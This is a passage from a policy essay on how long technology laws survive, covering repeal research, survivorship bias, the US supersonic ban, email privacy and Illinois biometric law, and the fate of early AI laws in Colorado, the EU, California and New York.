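If h is the same every year, a share (1 − h) of the laws survives the first year. The same share of those survives the second, which leaves (1 − h) × (1 − h), and so on. After t years the surviving share is

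S(t) = (1 − h)^t

If a law has a 2% chance of being repealed each year, its chance of lasting 20 years is 0.98^20, or about 67%. At 5% a year, it is 0.95^20, or about 36%. The difference of three percentage points would be hard to notice in any single year, but its effect is large over two decades. Half the laws are gone after roughly 34 years at the lower rate and 14 years at the higher one.

A surviving law's risk of repeal changes as it ages. Jordan Ragusa, an American political scientist, took a standard list of landmark laws that Congress passed between 1951 and 2006 and searched legal records for later repeals. In LegBranch's *The Likelihood of “Repealing Health Care”* (2010), he reports that the risk rises for about five Congresses, or ten years, and then falls steadily. The rise makes sense if opponents need several elections to win enough seats. The fall could mean that laws become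 safer as people build their lives and businesses around them, but it could also appear even if no individual law became safer.

If half of all laws always had a 10% chance of repeal each year and the other half a 1% chance, the average would be 5.5% in the first year. After ten years, only about 35% of the vulnerable laws would remain, against 90% of the sturdy ones, so the average chance of repeal among the survivors would be 3.5%. After twenty years it would be about 2.2%. The average falls only because the vulnerable laws tend to be repealed sooner, though it would look as if individual laws were becoming more secure with age. British Columbia's carbon tax may have been a vulnerable law that happened to last 17 years.

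### What predicts the end of a law

Three American research projects tried to find out which laws are at risk, and each counted something different.

Maltzman and Shipan (2008), in *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, studied whether and when Congress amended its significant laws. They found that a law was more likely to be amended if different parties had controlled the presidency and Congress when it passed, or if the House and Senate had been far apart ideologically. Laws written by strong, united coalitions went unamended for longer. Events after passage, including later elections and court rulings, also affected whether a law was amended.

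The study shows that compromise laws are amended more often, but not that they are more likely to be repealed. An amendment can strengthen a law as well as weaken it. Judged by its amendments, the Montreal Protocol would look unstable because its members kept bringing forward the end of CFCs. The finding therefore doesn't refute the view that a rule lasts longer when rival parties agree on it, as Sweden's did on driving on the right.

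Ragusa addressed that question more directly by counting repeals, and his result suggests the opposite. Laws passed under divided government were more durable, though the difference appeared only after a fairly long time. Both findings could be true, since a law that two parties negotiate may contain awkward bargains that soon need fixing even though neither party wants to repeal it. Ragusa also estimated that a later period of divided government cuts the hazard of repeal by 25%, and that the hazard falls by 20% if the party that passed the law keeps a majority in at least one chamber.

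However, he defines repeal very broadly, counting a law as repealed once Congress removes a single provision. In August 2010 he used the model to estimate a 52 to 59% chance that the next Congress would repeal some part of that year's health insurance law, depending on the midterm elections. Congress repealed one section, a tax-reporting rule for businesses, in April 2011. The law therefore counts as repealed in its second year, although it is still in force.

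Ragusa and Nate Birkhead later studied major repeals. They counted 89 between 1877 and 2012 in an article, *Parties, Preferences, and Congressional Organization*, and then wrote a book on the subject, *Congress in Reverse*. According to LegBranch's *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation?* (2015), repeals were most likely when a party returned to power after a long time in the minority and its members agreed with each other, as with the Republicans in 1995. Tax laws were among the most likely to be repealed, which fits the two carbon charges.

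The third project, Berry, Burden and Howell's *After Enactment* (2010), tracked spending on every federal domestic programme that began between 1971 and 2003 to see which ones Congress ended or cut. Its main finding was that a programme's risk depends on how far the party balance in Congress has shifted since its creation. Congress does end programmes, though people often suppose they last forever, and they are most at risk when the coalition that created them loses seats.

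All of this evidence comes from the United States, where repeal is hard. Where one party can control the whole legislature, a change of government is probably more dangerous to a law, and Canada's cabinet did not need a vote at all. Spending programmes differ from bans because their recipients will complain if they are repealed. The studies all found that a law's opponents matter at least as much as its text, and none found that good drafting alone protects a law from a hostile majority.

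A law can become easier to repeal when people doubt it will last. A summary of Maltzman's later project in the research grant database Grantome argues that people who expect a law to change will not spend money on complying with it. Colorado's legislature, for example, gave firms reason to wait when it postponed the state's AI Act before it took effect. Firms that wait have no investment in compliance to protect, which leaves the law with fewer defenders against repeal.

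### Counting only the survivors

Studying only the laws that lasted cannot show why they lasted, because the repealed laws may have had the same features. Suppose lawmakers passed 100 early rules and 40 are still in force after 20 years. A researcher finds that 32 of the 40, or 80%, carried heavy fines, and concludes that fines make rules last. But if 48 of the 60 repealed rules also carried heavy fines, the rate is the same 80%, and there is no evidence that fines helped.

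She could just as easily overlook something that does help rules last. Suppose that the main opposition party had supported ten of the 100 rules, and nine of those survived. Only nine of the 40 survivors had that support, so it looks unimportant. Yet 90% of the rules with opposition support lasted, compared with 34% of the others (31 of 90). She can see this only if she also looks up the rules that failed.

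Counting untested rules as successes causes a different error. Suppose legislatures have repealed three of ten early rules, and five of the remaining seven have never been tested. Seven of the ten rules survive, but only two of the five that faced a test held, which is 40%.

Counting years without pressure also distorts the hazard rate, the yearly chance that a rule is repealed. If the ten rules have been in force for a combined 300 years, three repeals give a hazard of 1% a year, and about 82% of such rules should last 20 years. If they were under real pressure for only 60 of those years, and all three repeals came then, the hazard under pressure is 5% a year, and about 36% should last 20 years of pressure. Britain's 14-day limit on embryo research has been in force for 36 years, but scientists have been able to approach it for only ten, so counting all 36 would overstate how long it has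 been tested more than threefold.

The correction can go too far, because some rules are less likely than others to come under pressure. Armies have had little reason to want blinding lasers, and that may never change. The 1% figure could be the better forecast for a ban like that. The 5% figure better suits a rule against something that people are likely to want very much.

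## What it costs when an early rule stays too long

A low hazard rate is good only if the law deserves to last. In 1973 the Federal Aviation Administration barred civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over the United States. It kept the ban for more than fifty years, and by then engineers could prevent the noise that had prompted it. In 1986 Congress gave old email less protection than new email, for a reason that had disappeared by about 2004. In 2008 Illinois passed a law on fingerprints and face scans. Hardly anyone used it for seven years, but it later cost Facebook $650 million.

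### The ban on supersonic flight

The FAA banned civil supersonic flight over land three years before Concorde, the Anglo-French supersonic airliner, carried its first paying passengers, but Americans already knew what a sonic boom was. In 1964 the government sent military jets over Oklahoma City to make about eight booms a day for six months, and by the end roughly a quarter of residents said they could not learn to live with them. Residents filed nearly 5,000 damage claims, mostly for cracked glass and plaster, and the government rejected the great majority. *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), the FAA's proposal to replace the ban, traces it to public anger at tests like these.

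In 1973 researchers did not know how strong a sonic boom people would accept, and the FAA had no good way to monitor booms across the country. It therefore limited speed, which anyone with the flight data can check. But a speed limit treats quiet and loud supersonic aircraft alike. Officials knew this and said they wanted to stop booms, not speed. They also said aircraft might one day fly supersonically without a boom reaching the ground, and they let the FAA authorise individual flights partly so that someone could prove this was possible.

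The ban's effect on aircraft projects is hard to separate from that of fuel prices. Pan Am and TWA gave up their options to buy Concordes in January 1973, two months before the FAA issued the ban, and Pan Am complained of the aircraft's short range and high running costs. However, the FAA had proposed the ban in 1970, so both airlines could see it coming. Only 14 Concordes entered airline service, almost entirely on ocean routes. Decades later, Boom Supersonic designed its planned airliner to cruise at 1.7 times the speed of sound over water and just below the speed of sound over land. Aerion, which was developing a supersonic business jet, closed in 2021 when it ran out of money. The greatest harm was probably that designers had little reason to make a quieter aircraft, because it would have had to slow down over land anyway. It is impossible to know how many aircraft companies would otherwise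 have designed.

A plane can avoid a sonic boom by flying only slightly faster than sound, at high altitude, in the right weather. Sound travels faster in the warmer air near the ground, so the shock waves bend upward before they reach it, leaving at most a low rumble. Boom Supersonic demonstrated this technique, called Mach cutoff, in February 2025 under one of the FAA's special authorisations.

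In June 2025 President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban on supersonic flight over land by 3 December. The agency published its proposal on 2 July 2026, seven months late, and took comments until 17 August, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight*. The proposal would let operators fly supersonically over land if they showed that the boom's pressure at the ground would not exceed 0.11 pounds per square foot, compared with about 2 for Concorde. The House passed a bill in March 2026 to force the change, and a Senate committee approved its own version in July. Until a final rule takes effect, companies need permission for each aircraft and test area. Hermeus, which builds fast aircraft, waited about three months for its permission, according to an FAA (2026) notice.

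Airlines will have to wait longer. The FAA does not expect anyone to apply to certify a new supersonic aircraft because of this rule alone, since the agency has not yet set limits on noise at takeoff and landing. It proposed such limits in 1990 and 2020 but finalized neither proposal. The international standard for sonic booms in flight is not due until about 2031.

Aero Corner's *The FAA's Supersonic Overland Rule Draws Fire Over Its Sonic-Boom Metric* reports that the environmental groups Earthjustice and the Sierra Club asked the FAA to drop the proposal, and that acousticians objected that pressure does not capture how loud or annoying a boom is. The pressure limit suits Mach cutoff, but it would exclude aircraft like NASA's X-59, whose long, thin shape should soften the boom into a thump. The FAA says that approach needs more research, which is reasonable. Still, the agency may be replacing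 a rule that Mach cutoff has made outdated with one written around Mach cutoff.

### Email older than 180 days

The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 required police to show a judge probable cause and get a warrant before making a provider hand over email it had stored for 180 days or less. For older email, investigators could use a subpoena, which needs no judge, or a court order, which requires less evidence than a warrant. They had to notify the customer but could delay the notice.

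Giving email less protection after six months made some sense at the time. Storage was expensive, and people downloaded messages to their own computers or lost them. Congress thought that a message left with a company for six months was more like a business record than a private letter. Then storage became cheaper. In 2004 Google offered each Gmail user a free gigabyte, and people began to keep their old messages. As a result, the law protected years of family correspondence less than it protected email from the past week.

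The courts did most to fix the law. Investigators had obtained about 27,000 emails without a warrant from the email provider of Steven Warshak, who sold herbal supplements. In 2010 a federal appeals court ruled in *United States v. Warshak* that people can reasonably expect their email to stay private, and that the 1986 Act was unconstitutional to the extent that it let the government read email without a warrant. The ruling was binding in only four states, but Google and other large providers began to require warrants everywhere. In 2013 a Justice Department official told Congress that there was no principled reason to treat email older than 180 days differently from newer email.

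In April 2016 the House voted 419 to 0 to require a warrant for email of any age. The bill died in the Senate, where some senators wanted to add new surveillance powers and civil agencies such as the Securities and Exchange Commission had objected because they cannot get warrants. The House passed it again in 2017, and it died in the Senate again. So the clause stayed in the law. It was harmless to most people as long as their provider insisted on a warrant, but a provider that did not know it could refuse might hand over email without one.

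### Fingerprints at the grocery store

Pay By Touch, a San Francisco company, let shoppers pay for groceries with a fingerprint linked to their bank account. It went bankrupt in late 2007, and its Illinois customers did not know who might buy their fingerprints. The state legislature responded by passing the Biometric Information Privacy Act in 2008. Under the act, a company must tell people in writing why it is collecting their fingerprint, voiceprint, or scan of the eye, hand or face, and get their written consent. It may not sell the data and must destroy it on a published schedule. People can sue a company that violates their rights for $1,000, or $5,000 if the violation was reckless or intentional.

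Hardly anyone sued until 2015, when Facebook users challenged the software that suggested names for faces in photographs. Companies argued that nobody had been hurt. The Illinois Supreme Court rejected this defence in 2019, ruling that people could sue without showing any injury beyond the violation itself. A mother had brought that case after the Six Flags amusement park took her 14-year-old son's thumbprint for a season pass. Facebook then settled for $650 million, and in 2021 it announced that it would delete more than a billion face templates. In 2022 Clearview AI, which had built a face recognition system from photographs on the internet, agreed to stop selling access to its database to most private companies in the country.

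Without private lawsuits the Illinois law would probably have done very little. Texas had a similar law by 2009, but only the state's attorney general could enforce it, and the first case came in 2022. In Illinois any customer or employee could sue, and lawyers had a financial reason to look for cases. Companies also had a motive to get rid of the Illinois law. In 2016 its original sponsor proposed narrowing it in a way that would have helped Facebook, then withdrew the proposal after an outcry.

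The same lawsuits exposed a flaw. Many of the defendants were ordinary employers whose workers clocked in by scanning a finger. In 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court ruled, in a case against the White Castle hamburger chain, that each scan was a separate violation. At $1,000 per scan, a worker who scanned a finger twice a day, 250 days a year, for five years could claim $2.5 million. White Castle estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion. The court said judges could award less and suggested that the legislature review the issue. In August 2024 Illinois limited each person to one recovery, however many times a company scanned the same finger, which cut the claim in this example to $1,000. Federal judges then disagreed about whether the limit applied to cases already under way.

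### The case for general law

Dickinson thinks laws written for one technology usually become outdated. People marvel at an invention, then fear it, then demand a law. When passenger elevators spread, many American states barred anyone under 18 from operating one that went faster than 200 feet a minute, a little over two miles an hour. Minnesota required licensed operators in 1901, but only in cities of more than 50,000. Meanwhile, judges decided most elevator accidents by asking whether the owner had taken reasonable care, the same test they applied to other kinds of accidents.

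Dickinson adds several reasons to expect bad laws even from well-meaning legislators. They cannot know how millions of people will want to use something new. Each voter loses only a little from a poor law, while a large company may gain a great deal by shaping it, so the companies already in the market tend to get rules they can accept. And agencies must go through so many steps to change a rule that the new version can be out of date before it takes effect.

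General law avoids much of this, in Dickinson's view, because it concerns conduct instead of tools. Defamation law can cover a chatbot that falsely accuses someone of a crime, because it has never required a person to compose the words. It requires that someone published the falsehood and was at fault. In 1983 a Georgia court heard a case about a telephone directory that had misprinted a garage's slogan, "Get it in gear", as "Get it in rear". Dickinson accepts that the law sometimes has to change, but wants changes to be rare and modest, and restrictions to follow demonstrated harm.

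The 180-day rule is the best evidence for this argument. Congress based the rule on what storage cost at the time, and a court later corrected it by applying a constitutional principle from the eighteenth century. But courts took a long time to apply that principle to email. In 1985 Congress's technology advisers found that email had weak or no legal protection, partly because the Supreme Court had held that people lose their claim to privacy in records they hand to a company. The Act required warrants for recent email 24 years before the court's decision in *Warshak*.

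The supersonic ban supports Dickinson's argument about delay, but gives less support to the one about capture. No company was making money from supersonic flights over land, and the people who benefited most from the ban were those living below. The organised interests wanted the ban lifted. In August 2025 the FAA held eight listening sessions on the ban's replacement, all with manufacturers and trade associations. It is also unclear whether general law would have dealt with sonic booms. Each boom does slight harm to many people, few of whom would find it worth suing, and most of the Oklahoma City residents who did file claims got nothing.

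In Illinois, general law would have offered even less, since people whose faces a company scans without asking can rarely prove a loss. The state's biometric privacy law did keep some products out. Google withheld a popular feature that matched users' selfies with paintings, and Sony did not sell its robot dog there. Small firms find written consent and lawyers harder to afford than Google does, as Dickinson would predict. However, Facebook, the dominant social network, paid the largest settlement, which suggests the law did not simply protect incumbents.

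Dickinson's own case study, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, also from 1986, may support the opposite conclusion. Congress aimed it at hackers who broke into government and financial systems, and made it a crime to exceed "authorized access". In 1996 it extended the Act to practically every machine connected to the internet. By then ordinary people used computers at work, and an employee who checked personal email against company policy was arguably a criminal. The Supreme Court narrowed the Act in 2021, by six votes to three, after prosecutors charged a police officer who looked up a licence plate for private reasons. The Act aged badly because its broad wording covered more and more activity as computers spread. Dickinson also concedes that although Congress tried to make the Copyright Act of 1976 neutral between technologies, video recorders and streaming still produced disputes nobody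 had foreseen.

Vague standards also cause problems. From 1995, Montana told daytime drivers only to go at a reasonable speed. The state supreme court struck the rule down in 1998 because drivers could not tell what it required.

Some early rules that name a technology or a number have aged well, and the fact lawmakers relied on helps explain why.

| Rule | What it limits | Fact behind it | Is it still true? |
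|---|---|---|---|
| Supersonic ban, 1973 | Speed | Supersonic aircraft send booms to the ground | Not always |
| Email rule, 1986 | Age of a message | People do not leave mail they value with a provider | No |
| Illinois biometric law, 2008 | Collecting body measurements without consent | People cannot replace a fingerprint or a face | Yes |
| Clean Air Act car limits, 1970 | Grams of gas per mile | The gases harm health | Yes |
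| 14-day limit on embryo research, 1990 | Days of growth | The primitive streak appears at about two weeks | Yes |

Five hand-picked cases prove little, but they suggest that a rule ages with its underlying fact, whether or not it mentions a technology. Carmakers could meet the exhaust limits with converters that did not exist in 1970, because Congress had limited the gases and left the method to them. The Illinois legislators were thinking of grocery stores, but because they had listed body measurements instead of payment machines, their law reached Facebook. (Computing-power thresholds in AI laws look more like the email rule, because engineers keep getting more out of the same amount of computing.)

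### Expiry dates and reviews

Lawmakers who worry that a rule will age badly can give it a *sunset clause*, which ends the law on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. Britain did this when it suspended hanging. The USA Patriot Act of 2001 set sixteen surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005, and Congress made fourteen of them permanent in 2006, so an expiry date guarantees no more than a vote. But that vote can change the law. The government had used one of the other two powers to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. When that power was due to lapse in June 2015, Congress had to decide whether to renew it, and ended the bulk collection.

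An expiry date also favours whoever gains when lawmakers do nothing. In 1994 Congress banned many semi-automatic "assault weapons" for ten years, and it let the ban lapse in 2004 although polls generally showed a majority for keeping it.

A ten-year sunset would have affected the three laws very differently. The FAA would probably have renewed the supersonic ban in 1983 and 1993, since it still had no good data on what booms people would tolerate. By 2013 NASA was studying how to avoid booms, and renewal would have been harder to defend. The Illinois law would have come up for renewal in 2018, while the Facebook case was pending and before the Six Flags ruling. Technology companies could have ended the law just by stalling the renewal bill, so the state might well have lost it just before it began to work.

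For email, the effect of a sunset clause would have depended on what expired. If the whole Act had lapsed in 1996, police could have read any stored message without a warrant, at least until a court objected. If only the weaker protection for old email had lapsed, the agencies that wanted to keep that rule would have had to win a vote, and in 2016 they would have had no supporters in the House. A sunset clause therefore seems safer on an exception, or on a number that depends on current technology, than on the protection itself.

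A scheduled review is gentler, because the law stays in force if nobody acts. The Montreal Protocol's members tightened their limits after such reviews. The House's supersonic bill would require the FAA to include a process for updating its noise standards as technology changes, according to AVweb's *House Moves to Bring Back Civil Overland Supersonic Flight*, and the FAA plans to include one in its final standard.

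Reviews help most when officials lack information. That was part of the problem with the supersonic ban, which prevented the flights that would have shown which booms people could tolerate. Only government research and special authorisations could provide that information. A review would not have helped with the email rule, because by 2016 the entire House agreed that it was out of date, but the Senate had not voted on changing it.

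### The cost of acting late

The history of Concorde shows a drawback of waiting for harm before imposing restrictions, as Dickinson prefers. New York's airport authority barred the plane from Kennedy Airport in 1976, after Britain and France had spent enormous sums building it. The two national airlines sued, both governments pressed their case in Washington, and in 1977 federal courts ended the ban because the authority had taken too long to set a noise standard. Flights began that November. The dispute was about takeoff and landing noise, which people living near the runway had to put up with until 2003. The FAA had met far less resistance when it banned supersonic flight over land in 1973, because no airline yet had such a route to lose.

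## How the first AI laws have fared

Sweden's parliament moved traffic to the right against the wishes of most voters, whereas many voters in the United States want more restraint on artificial intelligence than Congress or the states have enacted. In a September 2026 survey for the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, while 8% said it was developing too slowly (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

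Answers to survey questions about AI depend on the wording. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys with random samples and leaves out polls that anyone can sign up to answer. When a survey offered a middle option, many people chose it, but in all five surveys more people were negative about AI than positive. In the Pew Research Center survey, 52% were more concerned than excited and 9% were more excited than concerned.

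Most of the rise in concern about AI happened before any American state had passed a broad AI law. The concerned share was 38% in 2022 and 52% in 2023, and it has stayed between 50% and 52% since (Pew Research Center, 2026). The new laws have produced no visible backlash or satisfaction, though few Americans have yet lived under one.

People also want the government to do more. In early 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026) found that 65% said it had done too little to regulate AI and 8% said too much. Even among people who expected AI's effects to be very positive, 43% said "too little". In September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. That number is less impressive than it looks, because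 most people already think AI is moving too fast and would not see a slower pace as a drawback. Quinnipiac did not ask whether they would accept higher prices or worse products.

### Holding an opinion and voting on it

In an AP-NORC survey three weeks before the November 2026 midterm elections, 35% of adults named AI among the issues most important to their vote, compared with 85% for the economy and 84% for the cost of living (EconoTimes, *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms*, 2026). A week or two earlier, 71% of registered voters told Quinnipiac that they preferred candidates who supported stricter limits on AI (Quinnipiac University Poll, *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House*, 2026). These results are compatible, since a voter may like a candidate's position on AI and still vote based on the cost of living.

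It is also unclear which party would benefit. When Quinnipiac asked voters which party would handle AI better, the Democrats led 42% to 29%. When AP-NORC let people say they trusted neither party, 39% did, and the Democrats led only 23% to 21%. Voters who dislike seeing an AI law weakened therefore have no party they clearly trust to strengthen it again.

People care more about AI when it takes the form of a data centre. Quinnipiac found that 72% of respondents opposed an AI data centre in their own community, and in a Gallup survey 30% rated data-centre construction as extremely important to their vote for Congress. But most AI laws govern documents and procedures that the public never sees. Lax and Phillips found that state policy follows opinion more closely on issues that attract attention, so a legislature that cuts one of these procedures probably runs little political risk, even though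 two-thirds of Americans want more regulation.

### Colorado replaces its act before it starts

In May 2024 Colorado became the first American state to pass a comprehensive AI law. The act covered systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan, medical care or a place at school. It aimed to prevent *algorithmic discrimination*, in which such a system unlawfully treats people worse because of their race, sex or another protected trait. Governor Jared Polis signed it but complained that it would create a "complex compliance regime", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). He soon formed a working group to revise it.

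Colorado's AI act was due to take effect in February 2026. Legislators failed to agree on amendments in their regular 2025 session, and in a special session that August they could agree only to postpone the act to the end of June 2026. In April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued. EPIC, a privacy group that supported the act, reports in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) that the company alleged violations of free speech and equal protection, and that the Justice Department moved to join the case. Colorado's attorney general then agreed not to enforce the act, or any replacement passed that session, until two weeks after the court ruled on xAI's request for an injunction.

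The legislature repealed and replaced the 2024 act before it took effect and before the court had ruled. The House voted 57 to 6 for the new law, and Polis signed it on 14 May. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless the court intervenes.

| | 2024 act | 2026 replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Duty of care | Makers and users of a system had to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination | None |
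| Internal checks | Users had to run a risk management programme and assess each system's impact | None; companies keep records for three years |
| Reports to the state | Companies had to tell the attorney general about discrimination they found | None |
| Before a decision | Notice that a system is in use | The same |
| After a refusal | Reasons, correction of wrong data, appeal to a person | The same in outline, with an explanation within 30 days and human review where "commercially reasonable" |
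| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only, with 60 days to fix most violations until 2030 |

The legislature removed most of the internal duties the law would have placed on companies but kept most of what an applicant would see. The new law is also narrower. For example, it excludes tools that only summarise information for a human reviewer, and it largely exempts insurers and hospitals that follow other rules.

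Robert Rodriguez, the Senate majority leader, sponsored both laws. He said he was "maybe a little bit ahead" of his time with the earlier one, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026). He was ahead mainly in what he asked companies to do, because the harm he was worried about is old. At the signing, James Coleman, the Senate president, said he had applied for a job as Rashad and heard nothing, then got the same job two weeks later when he applied as James.

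Colorado's general anti-discrimination law still applies to software, so an employer breaks it if its system rejects applicants because of their race. Under the new act, courts divide liability between the system's maker and its user according to fault. Dickinson, who prefers general law to codes for particular technologies, would probably approve of this arrangement. Its weakness is that a rejected applicant sees only one decision, and bias usually shows only when hundreds are compared. The impact assessments would have required companies to look for it.

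Enforcement may also be weak, because neither version of Colorado's law gives applicants the right to sue. Private lawsuits gave Illinois's law on fingerprints and face scans its force.

### The European Union moves its dates

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 arranges its duties in tiers. It bans a few practices, such as building face recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting photographs from the internet. It sets separate duties for makers of general-purpose models like those behind chatbots. Its longest chapter covers high-risk systems, including those that sort job applicants or control safety parts in machines. The makers of these systems must manage risks, check their data, keep records and allow for human oversight.

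The EU AI Act's bans took effect in February 2025, and its duties for general-purpose models in August 2025. The high-risk duties were due to follow in August 2026, or a year later for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws. Regulation 2026/1744 moved these dates to December 2027 and August 2028. It kept the existing bans and added new ones on systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent or images of child abuse.

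The official reason was that the technical standards were not ready. The Act states its high-risk requirements in general terms, such as an "appropriate" level of accuracy. European standards bodies are supposed to turn these terms into specifications, and a company that follows an official standard is presumed to comply with the law. Without standards, each company would have had to guess what "appropriate" meant and hope that regulators in 27 countries agreed. The standards bodies had missed their 2025 deadline, and several governments had not yet named the authorities that would enforce the requirements.

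Critics saw the postponement as a retreat under pressure. In July 2025 the heads of more than forty European companies had asked for a two-year pause, and the American government had long complained about Europe's technology laws. The European Commission proposed the postponement that November in a package that also loosened privacy rules, and more than a hundred civil society groups and trade unions condemned the whole package as a rollback of digital rights. Critics could also point out that companies help write the standards, so the industry can gain time by working slowly on them.

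Both accounts are probably right. The standards were missing, and a legislature that wanted to enforce the duties on time could have published its own interim specifications, as the Act allowed. The Commission had wanted the duties to begin once standards were available, or on the two dates at the latest, but the European Parliament and the member states insisted on fixed dates in the final text. A further delay would therefore need another law.

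Congress did much the same with car exhaust in the 1970s, when it kept postponing the limits without repealing them. Carmakers at least knew the number they would eventually have to meet, whereas companies preparing for Europe's high-risk duties have to work from an unfinished specification. Systems already on the market when the duties begin are mostly exempt until their makers change the design significantly, so the delay may let a hiring system that goes on sale in 2027 avoid the duties for years.

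### Laws for the most capable models

A few American states have regulated the developers of the most capable AI models, usually called frontier models. California succeeded on its second attempt. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, undergo yearly audits and be able to shut a model down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, arguing that it focused on the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security.

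In September 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed SB 53, which relies on disclosure. It applies to developers who use more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model, though its main duties apply only to those with yearly revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks and then follow it. Developers must report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law also protects employees who raise concerns, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Because computing thresholds become outdated quickly, a state agency must recommend updates to the definitions every year.

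New York's RAISE Act lost its strongest clause before taking effect. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 barred developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as a hundred deaths. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. The amended act drops the ban on release and largely follows California's law, but it gives developers less time to report incidents, 72 hours, and creates an office to oversee them. It also cuts the maximum fine from $30 million to $3 million. The act takes effect in January 2027. Illinois passed its own frontier AI law in 2026.

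None of these states requires a regulator to approve a model before its release, and a developer that publishes a weak plan and follows it has mostly complied. The laws are much less strict than the proposals to ban superintelligence. Europe's rules for general-purpose models are stricter than California's, because the makers of the most powerful models must reduce serious risks whether or not they have promised to.

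### Attempts to override the states

Federal law can override state law on the same subject, which lawyers call *pre-emption*. House Republicans tried this first, putting a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws in the budget bill of May 2025. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban that July. According to EPIC, forty state attorneys general opposed the idea, including Colorado's, though Governor Polis supported it.

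The administration then tried to act without Congress. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes what followed. In March the White House published recommendations for a "minimally burdensome" national standard. In July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sought comments on a policy statement under which federal regulation would override a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflicted.

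EPIC objects that neither a president nor the FTC has the power to cancel a state law. It is clearly right about the president, since an executive order instructs federal officials and cannot repeal a state law. The courts must decide whether the FTC's argument works, and none had ruled on it by the end of November 2026.

An override that no court has tested can still influence a legislature. Colorado rewrote its AI act weeks after xAI sued over it and the Justice Department tried to join the case. Governor Polis and businesses had wanted changes since 2024, so the lawsuit probably affected the timing more than the outcome.

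In Congress, the leading proposal comes from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Their June 2026 draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). The bill they introduced, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from placing new obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. It would not affect general laws, protections for children or rules for businesses that use AI.

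California's and New York's frontier laws are mostly about transparency and incident reports, so this bill would affect the field where states have been most successful. It would have much less effect on Colorado's new law, which mainly concerns businesses that use AI.

Trahan has since moved further from the original draft. In November she published an outline under which federal law would override weaker state laws but leave stricter ones in place. Democrats take control of the House in January, which makes her version more likely to reach a vote there. Someone would still have to decide which laws are stricter, which is not obvious when, for example, one requires faster reports and another imposes heavier fines.

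As of early December 2026, no federal statute overrides state AI laws. Public opinion gives Congress little guidance on whether to pass one. In the Annenberg survey, 52% wanted the federal government to take the lead on regulating AI, but people can want that and still want states to be free to do more.

### What survived the cuts

| Law | Removed or postponed | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado | Duty of care, risk programmes, impact assessments, reports to the state | Notices, explanations, correction of data, human review |
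| EU AI Act | High-risk duties, by 12 to 16 months | Bans; duties for general-purpose models |
| California | Duty of care, audits and shutdown ability, all in the vetoed bill | Published plans, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers |
| New York | Ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models | Published plans, incident reports |

Lawmakers mostly kept disclosure requirements and dropped or delayed requirements to make systems safe. Europe kept its bans, which covered practices that few established companies depended on.

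Breadth is an obvious explanation. Colorado's 2024 act applied to employers, lenders, hospitals and schools across the state, many of which had bought their software and did not know how it worked. Europe's high-risk chapter likewise covers firms in dozens of industries. The main duties in California's law fall on a few rich companies. A broad law draws more opponents, and local employers can complain to a legislator they know.

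The cost of complying fits these cases better than breadth does. Colorado's replacement still covers hiring, lending, insurance, health care and education, and it passed easily once the costly duties were gone. New York's act applied to very few companies and still lost its ban on release. Sending a notice is cheap, but assessing every system for bias is a permanent expense, and a ban on releasing a model could cost its developer billions.

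The effect of lobbying is harder to separate from that of cost, because companies lobby hardest against the rules that cost them most. They also fought the provisions that survived, so their opposition alone can't have decided which ones fell. Laws had better chances when the industry was divided, as when the AI company Anthropic endorsed SB 53. That law required little new of Anthropic, since the leading developers were already publishing safety plans. As with the undemanding treaties that Downs and colleagues described, good compliance with such a rule would not show that it could restrain a company that wanted to stop publishing its plans.

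Another possibility is that lawmakers dropped duties that nobody yet knew how to perform. Only an expert can judge "reasonable care" or "appropriate" accuracy, whereas any regulator can count 15 days. This explanation fits the European postponement well and the Colorado repeal partly. It also fits New York's ban on release, since there is no agreed way to measure whether a model's risk is unreasonable. But a difficult duty is also an expensive one, and four laws are too few to show whether difficulty or expense led lawmakers to drop these duties.

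The record is also very short. California's frontier law has been in force for eleven months, and New York's and Colorado's have not taken effect. Europe's bans, the oldest of these rules, are less than two years old. None has faced a serious test yet, so none has *held* in the strict sense. Ragusa found that the risk of repeal for major American laws peaks after about ten years. If AI laws follow the same pattern, Europe's bans will be most at risk around 2035.

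## Proposed limits on AI systems that do not exist yet

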